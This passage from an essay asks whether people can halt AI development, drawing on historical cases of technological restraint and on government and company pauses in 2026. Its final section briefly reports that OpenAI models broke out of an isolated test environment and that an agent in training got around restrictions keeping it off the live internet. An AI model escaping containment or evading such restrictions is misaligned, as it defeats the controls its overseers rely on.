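Laziness also varies. People climb mountains and do crosswords because these things are hard. Downes and Mines (2026) argue in *There's nothing irrational about resisting AI* that effort can be worth making for its own sake. A painter develops by painting, so an AI picture is no substitute. Writing a letter of condolence shows that the writer cares, and a reader who learns that AI wrote it may feel that something is missing. Many people also believe that hard work makes them better people. Downes and Mines would happily automate washing dishes,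 because none of these reasons apply to it.

In an article that the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) recommends, Tim Moon replies that effort is a poor guide to the quality of thought, because plenty of laborious writing is empty. That is true, but it doesn't apply to the letter of condolence, where the effort is much of what the reader values. A better reply is that people can use AI and still make an effort. The University of Bath's *The curious case of wanting what we avoid* (2025) suggests that, instead of asking AI for a finished essay, students ask it for the hardest objections to their thesis and then defend the thesis. Students who do this are working hard, but they have still adopted AI.

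Competition further limits the objection, because an illustrator who has to sell pictures may not be able to ignore AI indefinitely, as someone who paints for pleasure can. The value people place on effort is a good reason to expect them to keep AI out of some parts of their lives, but a much weaker reason to expect a halt, especially in frontier development, where people who value their own effort rarely make the decisions.

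### Who gains from talk of inevitability

In his *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair* (2024), the economic historian Robert Skidelsky described the unstoppable march of the machines as the consensus view. Some of its promoters have a stake in it, as Eisikovits points out, because AI companies earn their money from adoption and benefit if customers think they have no choice. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, told a Carnegie Council podcast that people have come to see AI as something that happens to them, like rain. She said that "AI is not weather" and that a very small group of people decides what to build and could decide not to build it.

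A seller's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. Morris has no AI system to sell, and he believes a stronger version of the claim than most sellers do. Dignum's point about the small group is a stronger objection to the argument, but it applies mainly to frontier development. A few companies can decide not to train a larger model, but they cannot recall every copy of the models people already run on their own computers.

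Claiming that AI is inevitable can also help make it so. A government that believes all the others will go ahead has less reason to hold back. In the illustration with 20 actors, if a loss of confidence lowered each actor's probability of abstaining from 0.995 to 0.95, the chance of a complete halt would fall from 90 to 36 percent. Greenhalgh raises a moral version of this worry in *two things that bug me about arguments that generative AI is inevitable*. He finds the inevitability argument somewhat compelling and has helped schedule a course on AI, but he objects when people use the argument to avoid asking whether the technology is doing harm.

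Eisikovits cites the smartphone as evidence that people can change course. Smartphones had come to seem a fact of life when American school districts began to ban them, after evidence emerged that phones and social media were harming teenagers. The bans show that wide adoption need not be permanent everywhere. But schools have authority over their pupils and can see whether they are holding a phone, and most pupils presumably get their phones back at the end of the day.

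## Have societies held back technologies that people wanted?

Technological restraint means deciding not to develop or use a technology, or to delay or limit it, even though some people stand to gain from it. A school that bans smartphones is a small example. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that restraint is common on larger scales too. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed out of caution or for ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and a good deal of medicine. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year.

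Grace also thinks that economic forces are weaker than people suppose, even where nobody resists a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. Many people would have paid for penicillin, but they didn't know it was possible.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects a narrower class of cases, in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The Morris Theorem would lead one to expect people to give up a technology because it might hurt them, but not in order to spare strangers.

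It is hard to establish that a society has held back a technology people wanted. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa 2023) reviews three possible cases, including geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by methods such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. But a cooler planet would benefit nearly everyone a little, and no company could charge them all for it, so it is unclear who was really tempted to pursue it. Korzekwa regards this kind of uncertainty as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance.

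Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has compiled the longest list, with about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the law site Verfassungsblog, he notes that between 31 and 38 states have pursued or considered nuclear weapons and that most of them stopped. He also warns of a selection effect. Weapons that were never built are much less well known than those that arms control failed to prevent, so people who judge from memory will underestimate how often restraint has worked.

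Conversely, a technology that failed for ordinary reasons can be mistaken for an example of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States partly to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and gave the cars a short range. A list of 160 candidates is good evidence that people often drop technologies, but finding out whether they dropped something they wanted requires examining each case.

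### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. Warlords wanted them, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin described what happened after the Tokugawa family won control of the country. From 1607 its government, the shogunate, gathered the leading gunsmiths in one town and required official permission for every order, then ordered few guns itself. Samurai had trained for years with the sword and disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill them from a distance. Gunmaking dwindled and did not recover until American warships arrived in 1853, nearly 250 years later.

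Perrin hoped the story would show that people could give up nuclear weapons too, but specialists have found it oversimplified. The historian David Howell pointed out in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that the countryside was full of guns, which farmers used to keep boar and deer off their crops. The authorities licensed these guns and treated them more or less as farm tools. Samurai schools kept teaching gunnery. There was no general ban, although Maas's list includes "a 250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban".

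Guns barely improved under the shogunate. Japanese gunners in the 1850s still had matchlocks much like those of their great-great-grandfathers, while European armies had moved on to rifles. In the terms used for AI, the shogunate limited adoption only loosely but almost halted frontier development.

The shoguns acted out of fear of rebellion, as the maxim would suggest, and they could safely neglect their weapons because nobody was threatening to invade. Once American and European warships had made foreigners the greater danger, fear became a reason to rearm, and within fifteen years Japanese armies were fighting a civil war with imported rifles. Restraint lasted a long time, but only while the country had a single government and no armed rivals, which is rare.

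### Nuclear power

Electricity companies wanted nuclear power in the 1960s and early 1970s because it promised cheap electricity, and governments wanted it because it needed no imported oil. American companies ordered about 250 reactors and later cancelled roughly 120 of them. The United States has completed only two reactors begun since 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and begun in 2013, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023).

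Public fear was part of the reason. Protesters blocked a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, and their movement grew afterward. The movement never won a national ban, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

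Korzekwa suggests that a regulator might behave like this because officials get the blame if a plant they approve melts down, little credit if it runs well, and no blame for the plants they refuse. A frightened official who wants a quiet life will refuse. Here the motives described by the Morris Theorem lead to restraint, because the technology's benefits count for little in the official's decision.

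Greed also helped to stop nuclear power. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a project that would earn nothing for a decade. Companies were cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Some of the 120 cancellations were therefore business decisions that companies would have made without any protests.

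AI Impacts tries to price what the United States gave up. It assumes that under better rules nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal, and that a fifth of the country's 4 billion megawatt-hours a year could switch:

0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year

The switch would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution. But AI Impacts finds almost no direct saving if the plants replaced natural gas instead of coal, and gas has already displaced much of America's coal. So the temptation was probably worth less than $16 billion for most of the recent past.

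Germany is a clearer case, because its government closed nuclear plants that were already running. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to shut them all, and the last closed in April 2023. Closing the first half added $1.6 billion a year to the cost of running the electricity system and caused about 1,100 more deaths a year, mostly because power stations burned more coal. The reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion a year. Germans were trying to be safer, but on these figures they chose the more dangerous option, which fits Morris's remark that people rarely know what they are doing.

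France, meanwhile, gets about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. Only some countries held the technology back, and their restraint has begun to weaken. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in 2025. To help meet its data centres' large demand for power, Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy twenty years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to reopen. The reopening has more to do with greed than with any change in what people fear.

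### Biological weapons

Generals in several countries wanted biological weapons, which are cheap and can kill over a wide area. The United States made and tested them from the Second World War until November 1969, when President Richard Nixon renounced them, and it has kept to that decision for 57 years. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile them.

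Giving up biological weapons was not a great sacrifice. Germs act too slowly to stop an advancing army, and a change of wind can carry them back to the side that released them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, and its officials worried that cheap biological weapons would mostly help poorer countries. Grace includes biological weapons on her list of valuable technologies but wonders whether they "just aren't useful".

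The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s an organisation called Biopreparat, disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business, worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992, after defectors had described the programme to Western intelligence services.

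The convention has no inspectors, so neither side could be sure of the other, and some Soviet officials assumed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. Although both governments were under the same treaty, fear led the United States to hold back and the Soviet Union to pursue its programme. Korzekwa cites the Soviet programme as the best example of a government secretly doing something most people consider wrong.

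Even so, the Biological Weapons Convention probably did some good. A state that has to hide its laboratories can't openly recruit, publish or train its army to use what it makes. Maas counts biological weapons among the technologies that restraint slowed or made less effective, and no army has used them on a large scale since 1945. But the case is discouraging for anyone who needs perfect compliance, because the largest violator went unpunished for about twenty years.

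### Editing human embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to make them resistant to HIV. The girls can pass these changes on to their children. A third edited child was born in 2019. His patients were couples who wanted children and in which the man had HIV, and He Jiankui appears to have wanted to be the first to edit the genes of a baby.

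Scientists almost immediately condemned He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison at the end of 2019, and China has since made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the rules of 96 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited heritable editing and none expressly allowed it.

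Grace finds this restraint striking because countries reached it largely without a treaty, even though editing might make their populations more competitive. But the incentive to edit is weaker than this suggests. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by having a clinic test their embryos and choose a healthy one, and clinics can already prevent a father with HIV from passing it to his child. Any national advantage would take at least twenty years to appear, and few governments plan that far ahead. These gains are modest compared with the risks of prison for the doctor and harm to the child.

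Demand for embryo editing has not gone away. The three children born from embryos that He edited were the only publicly confirmed cases through 2025, but in that year several start-ups began raising money to pursue the technology. One of them, Preventive, announced about $30 million to study whether it can be safe. Scientific societies responded by calling for a ten-year moratorium. At the start of 2026, most of the laws restricting embryo editing were still in place, but the start-ups pursuing it had more money than He had. Restraint has held, with one known breach, for the roughly fourteen years since scientists first showed what CRISPR could do.

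### How AI differs

People who gave up these technologies usually had a substitute that did much of the same job. Germany had coal, Nixon had nuclear weapons, and parents had embryo testing. An office that gives up AI has to go back to paying people to do the work, which is slower and more expensive, but an office that skips only the next model can keep using its current one.

Maas lists several features that seem to have helped restraint in the past. Some technologies needed many years of work before they could earn any money, and a single institution often controlled the work and could cancel it. AI lacks these features or has them only weakly. Private companies build it and sell each version while they work on the next, so revenue from each version helps fund its successor. A commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* makes a similar comparison with nuclear power. A company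 can train and release an AI system within a year, so politicians who restrict it would be taking away profits that voters and investors can already see.

Software is also easy to copy. Inspectors can find a reactor because it stays in one place, but anyone who has an AI model's files can run it on suitable computers anywhere. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote both the essay and the AI Impacts study of nuclear power, argues that governments can prevent an invention much more easily than they can prevent its spread. Inventors need capital, skilled colleagues and the prospect of legal profits, all of which a hostile government can take away. Once a technology exists, Heninger adds, other countries can work from its designs and see its benefits. Guns in Japan roughly fit his argument, since farmers kept the old kind but nobody developed a better one.

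But training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features. A few governments acting together could restrict that supply, and the United States has used export controls on chips since 2022. Embryo editing has no comparable supply to restrict, because it needs only an ordinary fertility clinic and some cheap reagents.

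Korzekwa thinks the lessons of nuclear power will apply better to AI if powerful AI needs large facilities that are easy to track. But it is hard to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or updating a search engine. A rule that prevents most reactors also prevents most of the danger from them. Even with better inspection, the same might not be true of AI because, as Korzekwa points out, a single system might endanger everyone.

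### The halts of 2026

The US government and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, both restrained advanced AI in 2026. On June 2, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order was explicitly voluntary. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force OpenAI's rival Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

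One of the two, Claude Fable 5, was the public version of the other, Claude Mythos 5, and the Brennan Center (2026) described the government's action as a chaotic ban on its use by foreigners. For nineteen days, a government took away an AI system that people were already using, which many would have thought impractical. The halt affected only two products and had little effect on overall adoption, because people could still use older Claude models and those of other companies.

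Observers disagree about the motive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the officials weren't very frightened of the model and were continuing a feud with Anthropic, which had tried to limit military uses of Claude. If that is right, the episode is evidence of a government's power over a company, but not of its willingness to restrain AI.

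On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few vetted organisations. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The government has nevertheless kept a system of access before release, which the Center for American Progress calls voluntary "in name only".

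OpenAI began to hold back its development of AI after two of its models broke out of an isolated test environment in July. In August the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* added that the company's largest planned run was still on hold while smaller ones continued. On September 20, an AI agent in training got around restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models.

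The second pause was over by October 1. It covered only internal development, and ChatGPT kept running throughout, according to the newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI's researchers still lost up to eleven days while competitors could carry on.

But OpenAI had said from the start that it would resume once it had fixed the fault and tested the repair. A company can wait eleven days to make a product safer and still want to build it as soon as possible. The pause suggests that a frightened company will stop briefly, but it is weaker evidence that one would stop for years, with investors waiting and no repair in sight. It also didn't require any rival to stop, which is the hard part of a general halt.

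In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the call. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei also wants the US government to waive it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Many researchers at the leading companies had signed a letter in July asking for tools to "pace" development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause now but wanted the option of one later.

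OpenAI takes much the same position. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, it proposes limits on how capable AI should become relative to people, and also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The proposal would make developers prove that their safeguards work before they pass each threshold, but it doesn't specify where the first threshold should be, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).
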